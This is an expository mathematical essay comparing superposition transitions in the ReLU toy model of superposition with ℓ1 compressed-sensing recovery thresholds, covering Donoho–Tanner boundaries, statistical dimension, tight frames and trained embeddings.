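# Why the superposition boundaries of ReLU toy models need not match ℓ1 recovery thresholds

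## The toy model, compressed sensing and the two boundaries

A neural network layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as a text being in French, and researchers usually assume that the network represents each feature as a direction in its activation space. An $m$-dimensional space has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a layer represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions must overlap. The idea of superposition arose to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. Superposition can work only if most features are absent most of the time, because overlapping directions interfere with one another when many are in use at once.

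Compressed sensing, a field of applied mathematics, deals with a very similar problem, which is how few measurements are enough to recover a long vector when nearly all its entries are zero. In a small trained network, the set of features represented can change abruptly as the sparsity of the data or the width of the network changes. In compressed sensing, recovery goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing within a narrow band. These two boundaries look alike, but they need not coincide.

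### The ReLU toy model

The small network in question comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input is a vector $x$ with $n$ coordinates, one per feature. The coordinates are independent of each other. Each is non-zero (active) with a small probability $p$, and an active one takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, the embedding, compresses $x$ into a shorter vector $h$, and the model then has to rebuild the input from $h$ alone:

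$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

ReLU, the rectified linear unit, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The number $m$ is the width. Column $i$ of $W$ is the vector $w_i$ that stands for feature $i$, and if its length is close to zero, the model does not represent that feature at all. The same matrix does the compressing and, transposed, the reading out. Gradient descent adjusts both $W$ and the bias $b$ to make the expected weighted squared error small:

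$$L = \mathbb{E}\sum_i I_i\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2.$$

The weight $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Without the ReLU, superposition disappears. When all features are equally sparse, the best linear model represents the $m$ most important ones, each in its own dimension, and drops the rest.

Five unit vectors in a plane, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a pentagon, show what the ReLU and the bias do. Suppose feature 1 has value 1 and the others are zero. Multiplying by $W^\top$ takes the dot product of $h$ with each feature's vector, which gives readouts of 1 for feature 1, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours, and −0.81 for each of the two features on the far side. The nonzero readouts for the inactive features are interference from feature 1. The ReLU sets the negative readouts to zero without changing feature 1's. A bias of −0.31 brings the neighbours to zero too, but it also lowers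 feature 1's readout to 0.69. Longer vectors can compensate, and Elhage and colleagues report that trained pentagons have a slightly negative bias and vectors a little longer than 1. The compensation is imperfect because the bias subtracts the same amount whatever the feature's value, so a weakly active feature loses a larger fraction of its value.

When features 1 and 3, which have feature 2 between them, are both active with value 1, their vectors add up to 0.62 times the vector of feature 2. The readout with its bias then returns a small value for feature 2 and zero for features 1 and 3. No decoder could distinguish this input from feature 2 alone at 0.62, because both produce the same $h$. These errors add little to the loss when $p$ is small, because the loss averages over inputs and a given pair of features is active together with probability $p^2$.

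### Compressed sensing

Compressed sensing starts from the same equation, $h = Wx$, again with $x$ mostly zero and $m$ smaller than $n$. The matrix $W$ is called the measurement matrix, and the task is to find $x$ given $W$ and $h$. With $m$ equations in $n$ unknowns, there are infinitely many solutions. ℓ1 recovery picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For a suitable matrix, a width of order $k\log(n/k)$ is enough for this method to recover a vector with $k$ active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) contrasts ℓ1 recovery with a linear readout that compares $h$ only once with each feature's vector, which leaves interference on both active and inactive features.

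The two decoders already differ on the pentagon. When neighbouring features 1 and 2 have values 1 and 0.5, the ReLU readout, with unit vectors and a bias of −0.31, returns 0.85 and 0.5. ℓ1 recovery restricted to non-negative vectors returns exactly 1 and 0.5, and it is exact for any two neighbours at any non-negative values. Both decoders fail when features 1 and 3 are active at 1 each. ℓ1 recovery then returns feature 2 alone at 0.62, because this gives a sum of 0.62 and the true values sum to 2.

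The standard of success also differs. Compressed sensing is classically concerned with exact recovery of every coordinate's value. The toy model almost never achieves this, and its loss does not require it. Support recovery is an intermediate standard that requires identifying which features are active, but not their values. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard to the toy model's own readout, for features that are either 0 or 1.

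### What each field means by a boundary

In compressed sensing, researchers fix a matrix and a decoder and raise the number of active features until the decoder fails, so the boundary is specific to that matrix and decoder. Ivanitskiy and colleagues define such a limit for the one-step readout as the largest $k$ for which some choice of bias gives the right support on every input with at most $k$ active features.

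One of their examples packs 50 features into 25 dimensions so that the dot product of any two feature vectors is either 1/7 or −1/7. Six active features can then add at most 6/7 to the reading of an inactive one, so a bias of −6/7 sets the output of every inactive feature to zero. In the input they plot, the readings of all six active features stay above 6/7, so the readout recovers the correct support. A different set of six could fail, because the other five can lower an active feature's reading by up to 5/7. Their criterion guarantees recovery with this matrix only for up to three active features. The Donoho–Tanner boundary is a similar limit, but it applies to ℓ1 recovery with a random matrix and requires success almost always rather than always.

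A superposition boundary, by contrast, is a point where the embedding with the lowest loss changes, and no decoder has to fail there. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two features in one dimension, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. Storing only the first feature and always outputting 0 for the second gives an expected squared error of $p$. The alternative is to store the two features in opposite directions, $W = [1, -1]$. The ReLU then recovers both correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel, so the total expected error is $2p^2$. This is the lower error when $p$ is below 1/2.

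At $p = 1/2$, the ranking of the two options changes, but recovery does not. The opposed pair recovers three of the four possible inputs perfectly and fails on the fourth, whether $p$ is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. The crossing point also depends on what the model outputs for a dropped feature. Shi and colleagues point out that outputting the feature's mean beats outputting 0. This reduces the loss from dropping the feature to $p(1-p)$ and moves the crossing with the same opposed pair from 1/2 to 1/3.

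A diagram made from trained networks shows the solutions gradient descent found, which may not minimize the loss. For the pentagon, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the solution with the lowest loss.

### Onset and full representation

The toy model has at least two superposition boundaries. Onset is where features begin to share dimensions, and full representation is where every feature has a vector of appreciable length. An experiment by Elhage and colleagues with five features of unequal importance in two dimensions crosses both as sparsity increases. With dense features, the model gives the two most important ones a dimension each and ignores the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, the four most important form two opposed pairs and the fifth is still missing. At 90%, all five are represented, as a pentagon. Onset therefore lies below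 80%, and full representation between 80% and 90%.

In large models the two boundaries can be very far apart. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 are active on average ($p = 0.005$), with values between 0 and 2. They also show that a model without superposition is never the best one in this setting. If $m$ features have a dimension each, the model can represent one more by pointing it opposite to an existing feature. This removes the error of ignoring the new feature, which is proportional to $p$. It adds error only when both features in the pair are active, so the added error is proportional to $p^2$. For this $p$ and range of feature values, the error removed is about 200 times the error added.

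So at any width below 10,000, the lowest-loss model is already past onset, and there is no onset boundary to compare with compressed sensing. Guo and colleagues instead find a transition to full representation as the width grows. Below a critical width, the features split into two groups, one with vectors of appreciable length and one with vectors of almost zero length, even though all the features are statistically identical. Above that width, all the features have vectors of appreciable length.

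The transitions differ in how sharp they are. Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" loosely, for any discontinuous change, and their examples are tiny. The transition in compressed sensing is sharp only in the limit of many dimensions, and at finite size it is fast but gradual. At the transition to full representation, the fraction of features represented rises continuously to 1, though the way the loss depends on width changes there.

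### The suspicious parallel

Elhage and colleagues saw the resemblance themselves and listed four differences between their model and compressed sensing.

- **Decoder.** Compressed sensing solves an optimisation problem for each input. The toy model has a one-step readout: one linear map, a bias and one ReLU, with no iteration.
- **Embedding.** Compressed sensing requires a matrix with some guaranteed structure, such as the restricted isometry property, under which any small set of columns behaves almost like a set of perpendicular vectors. The toy model learns its matrix, and it will often ignore many features altogether to make the others easier to read.
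- **Importance.** The toy model can recover important features more accurately at the price of losing unimportant ones. Standard compressed sensing treats all coordinates alike.
- **Measure of sparsity.** Compressed sensing counts the non-zero entries of a vector. The toy model fixes the probability that each entry is zero.

They concluded that the toy model solves a similar problem by weaker means, so they used compressed-sensing results to put an upper bound on the amount of superposition. They were more cautious about the phase changes. In compressed sensing the change concerns recovery of the whole vector, whereas in the toy model it concerns what happens to a particular feature, and they saw no obvious way to connect the two. They still called the parallel "suspicious" and listed the connection among their open questions.

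It makes little difference whether sparsity is defined by the number of active features or by each feature's probability of being active. When each of 10,000 features is active with probability 0.005, the number of active features has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of about 7, so nearly every input has between 30 and 70. Guo and colleagues expect this variation to raise the width needed for full representation, but only through a correction that scales with the variance divided by the squared mean, which is 0.02 here.

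The list omits tolerated error, which is arguably more consequential than the items on it. Exact recovery either succeeds or fails, so it can have a threshold. Squared error can shrink gradually as the width grows, so a decoder judged by that standard may not have one.

That leaves four changes that could shift or remove the compressed-sensing boundary: a learned embedding, a one-step readout, importance weighting and tolerated error. These need not all act on the same thing. Importance, for example, does not appear in ℓ1 recovery, but it directly moves a loss minimum. In the two-feature example, giving the second feature an importance of 0.1 reduces the loss to $0.1p$ for dropping that feature and to $1.1p^2$ for the opposed pair, so the two losses are equal at $p = 1/11$ instead of $1/2$.

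### A common example

Holding the data fixed and varying the rest shows what each change does. The data have $n = 10{,}000$ features with non-negative values, of which $k = 50$ are active. Guo and colleagues trained their model with these numbers, so theory and experiment can be compared directly. There are about $10^{135}$ ways to choose the 50 active features, too many for any decoder to try one by one.

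The sign condition matters for ℓ1 recovery. In the pentagon with neighbours 1 and 2 both active at value 1, ℓ1 recovery finds the correct pair if it is restricted to non-negative vectors. If negative values are allowed, it returns −1.62 on feature 4 instead, because this produces the same $h$ with a sum of absolute values of 1.62 rather than 2.

Exact recovery needs a width of at least 50 dimensions, because even a decoder that knew which features were active would have to solve for 50 unknown values. At a width of 10,000 there is no compression, so there is nothing to recover. The expression $k\ln(n/k)$, without a constant factor, is about 265. The required width depends on the embedding, the decoder and the standard of success, and it may fall below 50 if that standard tolerates error.

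## ℓ1 minimisation with a random matrix

The Donoho–Tanner boundary is a theorem about one particular system. The embedding $W$ is a matrix of independent Gaussian entries that no training ever adjusts, the input $x$ has no connection with $W$, and the decoder solves an optimisation problem for every $h$ it receives. If active features may have either sign, the problem is

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i |z_i| \quad \text{subject to } Wz = h.$$

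If all values are known to be non-negative, as in the toy model, it becomes

$$\text{minimise } \sum_i z_i \quad \text{subject to } Wz = h,\; z \ge 0.$$

Both are linear programmes, which standard software solves exactly. In *Living on the edge*, Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) count an attempt as a success only when the true $x$ is the problem's only solution.

### Recovery as a question about faces

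Non-negative vectors whose coordinates sum to 1 form a simplex, which generalises the triangle and tetrahedron to higher dimensions and has one corner per feature. A vector with $k$ active features lies on the face that joins those features' corners. Multiplying by $W$ maps the simplex from $n$ dimensions into $m$, and recovery depends on how this changes that face.

In the pentagon example, the simplex has five corners and ten edges, and its image in the plane is the pentagon. Five edges map to the pentagon's sides and the other five to its diagonals, which run through the interior. If features 1 and 2 are active, $h$ (scaled so that the values sum to 1) lies on a side. No other mixture of the five vectors with a total of 1 gives the same point, and any mixture with a smaller total falls short of the side, so the programme returns the right answer. If features 1 and 3 are active, $h$ lies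 inside the pentagon, and another mixture gives the same point with a smaller total. This is why the programme returned feature 2 alone at 0.62 when features 1 and 3 both had value 1. Five of the ten edges map to sides, so the success rate for two active features is one half.

When values can have either sign, the relevant shape is the cross-polytope, the set of vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1 (an octahedron in three dimensions). With five features it has ten corners, two per feature, and 40 edges. The pentagon embedding flattens it to a regular decagon, which keeps only ten of those edges as sides, so the success rate falls to a quarter. Features 1 and 2 failed once negative values were allowed because the reversed vector of feature 4 is a corner of the decagon between them.

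The same count works for any fixed matrix whose columns are in general position, as Donoho and Tanner (2009), in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*, explain. Write $Q$ for the simplex or the cross-polytope and $f_{k-1}$ for the number of faces with $k$ corners. Then

$$\text{fraction of } k\text{-feature inputs recovered} = \frac{f_{k-1}(WQ)}{f_{k-1}(Q)}.$$

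For the cross-polytope, inputs with the same active features but different signs count separately.

This ratio behaves very differently in the plane and in high dimensions. With 100 vectors spaced evenly round a circle, only 100 of the 4,950 pairs are sides of the polygon, so nearly all pairs fail. But if $m$ is a fixed fraction of $n$ and both are large, $n$ random points in $m$ dimensions all lie on the surface of their convex hull. The line segment between a typical pair also lies on the surface, as does the simplex spanned by a typical set of $k$ points, until $k$ reaches a predictable limit.

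### The theorem

That limit is the Donoho–Tanner boundary. Let $n$ grow while $m/n$ and $k/m$ stay fixed. There are two curves, $\rho_+(m/n)$ for the simplex and $\rho_\pm(m/n)$ for the cross-polytope, such that

$$\frac{f_{k-1}(WQ)}{f_{k-1}(Q)} \;\to\; \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k/m < \rho(m/n),\\ 0 & \text{if } k/m > \rho(m/n). \end{cases}$$

The simplex curve is higher, so knowing that the values are non-negative always helps. When the width is half the number of features, ℓ1 recovery works for up to $0.558m$ active features if they are known to be non-negative, but only $0.385m$ if their signs are unknown. Donoho and Tanner (2005) give these values in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension* and credit Vershik and Sporyshev with the first proof that such a threshold exists for the simplex.

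The change is abrupt because the fraction of faces lost in the projection depends exponentially on $n$. An exact formula gives the expected number of lost faces as a sum over the larger faces that contain them. Each term is a count multiplied by two angles, and all three factors grow or shrink exponentially with $n$. The fraction lost therefore behaves like $e^{n\Psi}$, where $\Psi$ depends only on $m/n$ and $k/m$. It vanishes as $n$ grows while $\Psi$ is negative, and the boundary is where $\Psi$ reaches zero.

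### A formula for the required width

The face-counting expressions for the two curves are cumbersome. A second route to the same boundary gives a formula that fits on one line.

A candidate $x + d$ near the true $x$ is consistent with $h$ only if $Wd = 0$, so $d$ must lie in the null space of $W$, a randomly oriented subspace of dimension $n - m$. ℓ1 minimisation could return this candidate instead of $x$ only if its sum of absolute values is no larger than that of $x$. The directions $d$ with this property form the descent cone. ℓ1 recovery succeeds exactly when the null space and the descent cone intersect only at the origin.

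Two subspaces in general position meet only at the origin if their dimensions add up to no more than $n$. Amelunxen and colleagues proved that cones obey nearly the same rule if their dimension is replaced by a "statistical dimension", the mean squared length of a standard Gaussian vector's projection onto the cone. Recovery is likely to succeed when the statistical dimension plus $n - m$ is below $n$, that is, when $m$ exceeds the statistical dimension.

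For ℓ1 recovery the calculation separates into coordinates. The squared length of the projection equals the squared distance from the Gaussian vector $g$ to the polar cone, the set of vectors that make an angle of at least 90° with every direction in the descent cone. For some $\tau \ge 0$, a vector in the polar cone has the value $\tau$ (with the feature's sign) at each active coordinate and anything between $-\tau$ and $\tau$ at each inactive one. In the non-negative problem the lower limit disappears. An active coordinate thus contributes $1+\tau^2$ on average, and an inactive one contributes only when $g_i$ falls outside the permitted range. Choosing the best $\tau$ gives

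$$m^* = \min_{\tau \ge 0}\Big\{ k(1+\tau^2) + c\,(n-k)\big[(1+\tau^2)\,\Phi(-\tau) - \tau\varphi(\tau)\big] \Big\},$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, $c = 1$ for non-negative values and $c = 2$ for values of either sign.

The signed version is a result in *Living on the edge*. Both versions rearrange a formula that Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) derived for an iterative decoder in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*. They found that the formula matched the face-counting curves to numerical precision. In *Accurate Prediction of Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Johnstone and Montanari (2013) interpreted $m^*/n$ as the worst-case error of a simple thresholding rule on noisy data.

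### The common example

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $k = 50$, the minimum for non-negative values is at $\tau \approx 1.95$. The 50 active features contribute about 240 dimensions and the 9,950 inactive ones about 67, so the boundary is at a width of about 307. If the signs are unknown, the minimum moves to $\tau \approx 2.16$ and the boundary to about 354.

Both numbers are well above the minimum needed for $h$ to identify the feature vector. A random $W$ with $2k+1 = 101$ rows gives a different $h$ for every vector with 50 active features, but finding the right vector would mean searching through the possible sets of active features. The extra 200 or so dimensions allow a decoder to recover it in reasonable time.

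When $m$ is much smaller than $n$, both curves approach the same simple law,

$$m \approx 2k\ln(n/m).$$

For the common example, the law gives about 339, between the two exact values. Its logarithm contains $n/m$, and using $n/k$ instead would give 530, which is much too high. The law has no term for the signs, and Donoho and Tanner remark that the agreement between the two curves in this limit is surprising, given how far apart they are at moderate $m/n$. At a width of about 300, knowing the signs still reduces the number of dimensions needed by 47.

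The theorem describes a limit in which $k$, $m$ and $n$ grow in proportion. A width of 307 for 10,000 features is only 3% of $n$, but there are good reasons to trust the formula there. In the 2005 paper, Donoho and Tanner extended the result to cases where $n$ grows much faster than $m$. They also ran 44,000 trials with 10,000 coordinates, at widths from 10 to 100, and the change from success to failure followed both curves. For the signed case, Amelunxen and colleagues bound the gap between $m^*$ and the true statistical dimension by $2\sqrt{n/k}$, which is 28 dimensions here.

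At finite size, the success rate changes gradually across a band of widths, centred close to the width at which half of all attempts succeed. The band's extent in $k/m$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In Donoho and Tanner's signed trials with $n = 1{,}600$, the success rate fell from 90% to 10% as $k/m$ rose by about 0.04, and the halfway point was within 0.002 of the theoretical curve. Those trials covered widths between 20% and 80% of $n$, so applying the result to the common example is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests a band a few tens of dimensions wide. The proved bound, with the explicit constant in *Living on the edge*, is much looser and requires a margin of nearly 700 dimensions for 99% certainty.

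Random variation in $k$ widens the band by a similar amount. Each active feature beyond 50 raises the non-negative boundary by almost 5 dimensions, so at a width of 307, ℓ1 minimisation recovers only about half of the inputs in Guo and colleagues' data. Recovering inputs with up to 70 active features takes a width of about 400.

### Almost every vector, or every vector

The theorem guarantees success on almost every input, so some inputs may still fail. Donoho and Tanner call the corresponding threshold weak. Their strong threshold is the point below which, with probability close to 1, ℓ1 minimisation with a single random matrix recovers every vector with $k$ active features. In terms of faces, the weak threshold allows a negligible fraction to be lost, while the strong threshold allows none.

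| Standard | Limit on $k/m$ at $m = n/2$, non-negative | Limit on $k/m$ at $m = n/2$, either sign | Width for the common example, non-negative | Width for the common example, either sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every vector (weak) | 0.558 | 0.385 | 307 | 354 |
| Every vector (strong) | 0.134 | 0.089 | about 870 | about 1,020 |

The strong widths for the common example come from solving numerically for the point where Donoho and Tanner's exponent for the number of lost faces reaches zero. The strong threshold also has a short formula, which for non-negative values is $m \approx 2ek\ln\big(n/(2\sqrt{\pi}\,m)\big)$. It differs from the weak law by a factor of $e$ and a change inside the logarithm. The formula converges slowly, and at the size of the common example it gives about 480, little more than half the correct figure.

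Between the two thresholds, failures exist but are extremely rare. At a width of 700, the same exponent implies that, on average, around $10^{60}$ of the $10^{135}$ possible sets of 50 non-negative features are unrecoverable, so no experiment with randomly chosen inputs would find one. Donoho and Tanner make the general point that the strong threshold is not observable in practice, and that theory aimed at it gives a much more pessimistic picture than trials do.

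The criterion that Ivanitskiy and colleagues apply to the one-step readout is a strong guarantee, so it should be compared with the strong threshold, a width of 870. A limit for typical inputs should be compared with the weak threshold, a width of 307. The strong threshold also applies to inputs chosen after seeing $W$, since the weak one assumes that the matrix and the input are unrelated.

### What does not move the boundary

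The sizes of the active values do not affect whether ℓ1 minimisation recovers them. Whether a face survives depends on which features are active and on their signs, and ℓ1 minimisation recovers either every point in the interior of a face or none of them. A feature with value 0.001 is recovered as exactly as one with value 1. It also makes no difference whether values range from 0 to 1, as in the experiments of Elhage and colleagues, or from 0 to 2, as in those of Guo and colleagues. Donoho and Tanner warn that this invariance does not hold for methods of finding sparse solutions other than the two ℓ1 programmes.

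Importance has no effect either, because the programme contains no weights and the matrix is random, so no feature gets a better position than another. Putting weights inside the ℓ1 sum would make a different decoder. The theorem of Amelunxen and colleagues covers any convex objective, so the weighted version would also have a sharp threshold, but its location would depend on which features were active. By the calculation above, a feature with weight $a$ adds $1 + a^2\tau^2$ when it is active, so a low weight makes it easier to recover. When the feature is inactive, the same low weight narrows the range that adds nothing from $\tau$ to $a\tau$, which makes the feature harder to keep at zero.

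The boundary also does not depend on a loss function. Below it, the error is exactly zero on almost every input, so any reasonable measure of error gives the same result. Above it, the theorem counts any inexact answer as a failure, whether it is off by a thousandth or wrong everywhere. Replacing squared error with absolute error, or weighting one feature a hundred times more than another, would not change 307 or 354.

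The proof uses the Gaussian matrix because it relies on the null space having a uniformly random orientation. But *Universality in Polytope Phase Transitions and Message Passing Algorithms* (Bayati, Lelarge and Montanari, 2015) proved that the signed curve is the same for a broad class of random matrices with independent entries.

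## ℓ1 minimisation with a designed or learned matrix

The face-counting formula also gives the success rate of ℓ1 recovery for a trained embedding, but the boundary at a width of 307 depends on the matrix being Gaussian. A different matrix may keep more or fewer of the simplex's faces.

### Random matrices without Gaussian entries

In their 2009 paper, Donoho and Tanner tested eight kinds of non-Gaussian random matrix. Some had independent entries drawn from {0, 1}, {−1, 1} or {−1, 0, 1}, the last with up to 90% zeros. Others consisted of randomly chosen rows of a cosine-transform or Hadamard matrix, whose rows are orthogonal. One kind had the same small number of ones in every column and zeros elsewhere. They tested each kind with both non-negative and signed inputs, for a total of 16 test suites.

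In each setting they solved 200 random problems and compared the success rate with that of 1,000 Gaussian problems of the same size. An answer counted as correct if it matched the true vector to six digits. The experiment took 2,948,000 optimisations and 6.8 years of processor time. At the largest sizes, mostly 1,600 features, they plotted the points where half the attempts succeeded. Judged by eye, the points for every kind of matrix followed the two theoretical curves.

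Statistical tests can detect much smaller differences. Most individual comparisons found no difference, but the gap between the success rates and the Gaussian ones varied systematically with $m/n$, so Donoho and Tanner rejected exact agreement at finite size. The gap shrank as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and allowing for a difference that persists as $n$ grows did not improve their statistical model. They settled on this model before analysing two of the eight kinds of matrix, and it described those two equally well.

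The sparsest matrices matched the theoretical curve worst. With 200 features, the halfway point for matrices with 90% zeros lay below the curve by about the width of the transition band. Short, sparse columns easily become linearly dependent. A column of 20 entries, each zero with probability 0.9, is entirely zero 12% of the time, and no decoder can recover a feature whose column is zero. With 300 entries, a column is practically never entirely zero.

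Proofs followed for matrices with independent entries. Bayati and colleagues let the distribution vary from entry to entry, as long as each has mean zero, variance one and light tails. Each entry must also include a Gaussian component, which can be arbitrarily small and which they regard as an artefact of the proof. Oymak and Tropp (2015), in *Universality Laws for Randomized Dimension Reduction, with Applications*, need no Gaussian component and allow heavier tails, but require symmetric distributions. They prove that the rule based on the statistical dimension still holds for such matrices. The rule applies to any convex cone, so the result covers non-negative values as well as signed ones. The result's margin of error is small relative to $n$, which is less informative for the common example, where the boundary is only 3% of $n$.

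Neither theorem covers a trained embedding, whose entries are not independent because gradient descent adjusts them together. Oymak and Tropp doubt that independence is essential, citing the structured matrices in Donoho and Tanner's experiment. But training creates a particular kind of dependence by arranging the columns to interfere as little as possible.

### Tight frames and the Welch bound

When $n$ unit vectors share $m$ dimensions and $n > m$, their overlaps (the dot products $c_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$) cannot all be zero. The Welch bound is the smallest value their mean square can take:

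$$\text{average of } c_{ij}^2 \text{ over } i \ne j \;\ge\; \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}.$$

The proof uses the $n \times n$ matrix of dot products, $W^\top W$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are non-zero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of the squared entries. This sum is smallest when $m$ eigenvalues each equal $n/m$, so it is at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting $n$ for the diagonal and dividing by the number of remaining entries, $n(n-1)$, gives the bound.

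Vectors that attain the bound form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions evenly, so $WW^\top = (n/m)I$. The pentagon is a tight frame because its overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81 occur equally often and their squares average 0.375, which equals its bound of $3/8$. The arrangement of 50 features in 25 dimensions with overlaps of ±1/7 is also a tight frame. Its overlaps all have the same size, so it is also equiangular, and no arrangement of 50 vectors in 25 dimensions can have a smaller largest overlap.

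Random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$. With 10,000 features and a width of 307, the Welch bound on this quantity is only 3% lower, so the best possible arrangement reduces the root-mean-square overlap from 0.0571 to 0.0562. The possible reduction is much larger when $m$ is a large fraction of $n$, the number of features. At $m = n/2$, the bound on the mean squared overlap is half the random value.

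Reducing the overlaps between columns need not help ℓ1 minimisation, which does not use them directly. Multiplying both sides of $Wz = h$ by an invertible matrix $A$ leaves the solutions unchanged, so ℓ1 minimisation returns the same vector for $AW$ as for $W$. If $W$ has full row rank, setting $A = (WW^\top)^{-1/2}$ makes the rows of $AW$ orthogonal and equal in length, which is the tight-frame condition up to a scale factor. If $W$ is also Gaussian, with 307 rows and 10,000 columns, the columns of $AW$ have nearly equal lengths, with a spread of about 4%. $AW$ is then very close to an equal-length tight frame, but its ℓ1 boundary is still exactly the Gaussian one.

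In *Deterministic matrices matching the compressed sensing phase transitions of Gaussian random matrices*, Monajemi, Jafarpour and colleagues (2012) found that frames with no randomness also gave the same boundary as random matrices in tests. Dudeja, Sen and Lu (2023) list some of the matrices tested in *Spectral Universality of Regularized Linear Regression with Nearly Deterministic Sensing Matrices*. One family places an identity matrix beside a matrix of sine waves, and several others are equiangular tight frames with complex entries, which have the smallest possible overlaps.

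Dudeja and colleagues prove a result that partly explains this. They take a fixed matrix and flip the sign of each column at random. For an equal-length tight frame, their main requirement is that the overlaps between columns shrink about as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, with $m/n$ held fixed. After any fixed number of steps, a standard iterative algorithm for penalised least squares then has the same error, in the limit of large $n$, as it does with a randomly rotated matrix with the same singular values. To extend this result to the minimiser itself, they need either a strongly convex penalty or a matrix with no null space. Plain ℓ1 minimisation with $m < n$ has neither, so the theorem does not establish the Donoho–Tanner boundary for these matrices.

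The assumption of random signs also doesn't fit the toy model, whose active values are non-negative. When active values are equally likely to be positive or negative, flipping the sign of a column makes no difference on average, because it has the same effect as flipping the sign of the value. This symmetry doesn't hold for non-negative values, so an embedding could gain by making some overlaps negative rather than positive.

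Without the condition on the size of the overlaps, attaining the Welch bound does not guarantee good ℓ1 recovery. Suppose the 10,000 features form 5,000 opposed pairs, and each pair has its own dimension. The vectors are equally long and attain the Welch bound, since each has an overlap of −1 with its opposite and zero with all the others. But if both features in a pair are active, ℓ1 minimisation returns at most one of them. With 50 active features, about 11.5% of inputs contain such a pair, whereas a Gaussian matrix of the same width, 5,000, would almost never fail.

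### Matrices that do better than random ones

Some matrices do much better than random ones on non-negative vectors. Donoho and Tanner point to the classical example of cyclic polytopes. To construct one, give feature $i$ the angle $\theta_i = 2\pi i/n$ and the vector

$$w_i = (\cos\theta_i,\ \sin\theta_i,\ \cos 2\theta_i,\ \sin 2\theta_i,\ \dots,\ \cos k\theta_i,\ \sin k\theta_i),$$

which has $2k$ entries. For $k = 1$ and five features, this is the pentagon.

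ℓ1 minimisation with this matrix recovers every non-negative vector with $k$ active features. To see why, take any such vector $x$ and multiply together one factor for each active feature $j$:

$$P(\theta) = \prod_{j\ \text{active}} \big(1 - \cos(\theta - \theta_j)\big).$$

This function is zero at the angles of the active features and positive everywhere else. Expanding the product gives a positive constant plus a weighted sum of the sines and cosines that make up the feature vectors, so $P(\theta_i) = c + a \cdot w_i$ for some $c > 0$ and some vector $a$. Now let $z$ be any non-negative candidate with $Wz = h$. Since $x$ gives the same $h$, and $\sum_i x_i P(\theta_i) = 0$,

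$$\sum_i z_i P(\theta_i) = c\Big(\sum_i z_i - \sum_i x_i\Big).$$

The left side cannot be negative, so no candidate has a smaller sum than $x$. A candidate with the same sum can use only the active features, so by linear independence it must equal $x$.

For 50 active features, the required width is 100, while a Gaussian matrix needs a width of about 870 for the same guarantee. No matrix can give this guarantee with a width much below 100, because cyclic polytopes have the most faces possible for their dimension and number of corners.

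However, this arrangement is extremely sensitive to errors in $h$. With 10,000 features, the vectors of neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, so a tiny error could make the decoder return the wrong feature. The toy model's one-step readout could not separate them, so training on the toy model's loss pushes the embedding away from this arrangement.

A matrix can also improve on 307 by exploiting patterns in the data. Suppose that 1,000 common features always supply 45 of the 50 active ones, and the other 9,000 supply five. A single Gaussian matrix gains nothing from this because it treats all features alike. If each group has its own dimensions and Gaussian matrix, ordinary ℓ1 minimisation splits into two smaller problems. Their boundaries are at about 155 and 47 by the formula for the required width, so a total width of about 202 is enough.

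Training can find patterns of this kind. When Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, the frequent ones took up more of the available dimensions. In the common example, though, the features are independent and equally frequent, so there is no such pattern to find.

Giving some features zero vectors also lowers the boundary, because those features contribute nothing to $h$. If only 5,000 of the 10,000 features have non-zero vectors, an average of 25 of them are active. When the fraction of active features stays the same, the required width is proportional to the number of features, so the boundary halves to about 153. At a width of 200, ℓ1 minimisation would return the represented features exactly on most inputs, whereas with a Gaussian matrix for all 10,000 it would nearly always return a wrong vector.

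Giving some features zero vectors does not improve exact recovery. The decoder always returns zero for those features, so it can recover the input exactly only if all 50 active features are among the 5,000 represented ones, and the chance of that is less than one in $10^{14}$. Zero vectors help only if partial recovery counts.

### The matrix that training produces

Before training, the embedding is close to a Gaussian matrix. Guo and colleagues start each feature vector at a random point on the unit sphere. To find out what training adds, they compared the ordinary toy model with two restricted versions of it:

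- **Equal norms.** All feature vectors must have the same length, but training can change their directions, their common length and each feature's bias.
- **Frozen directions.** The feature vectors keep their random starting directions, and training adjusts only two numbers, a common length and a common bias.

Neither version can drop features, so neither has the transition to full representation. With 50 active features and widths of 350 or more, the ordinary model represents every feature, and the equal-norm version has very nearly the same loss, vector lengths and biases. Guo and colleagues therefore treat the two as equivalent in that range, and expect the overlaps they measured in the equal-norm version to be the same in the ordinary model.

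With 10,000 features, of which 10 are active on average, the mean and variance of the overlaps both reach their theoretical minimums. The minimum mean is $-1/(n-1)$, which occurs when the vectors add up to zero. The minimum variance is the Welch bound, so the trained vectors form a nearly tight frame. The pentagon also attains both minimums, with a mean overlap of $-1/4$. When the directions are frozen, the variance stays at $1/m$, the value for random vectors.

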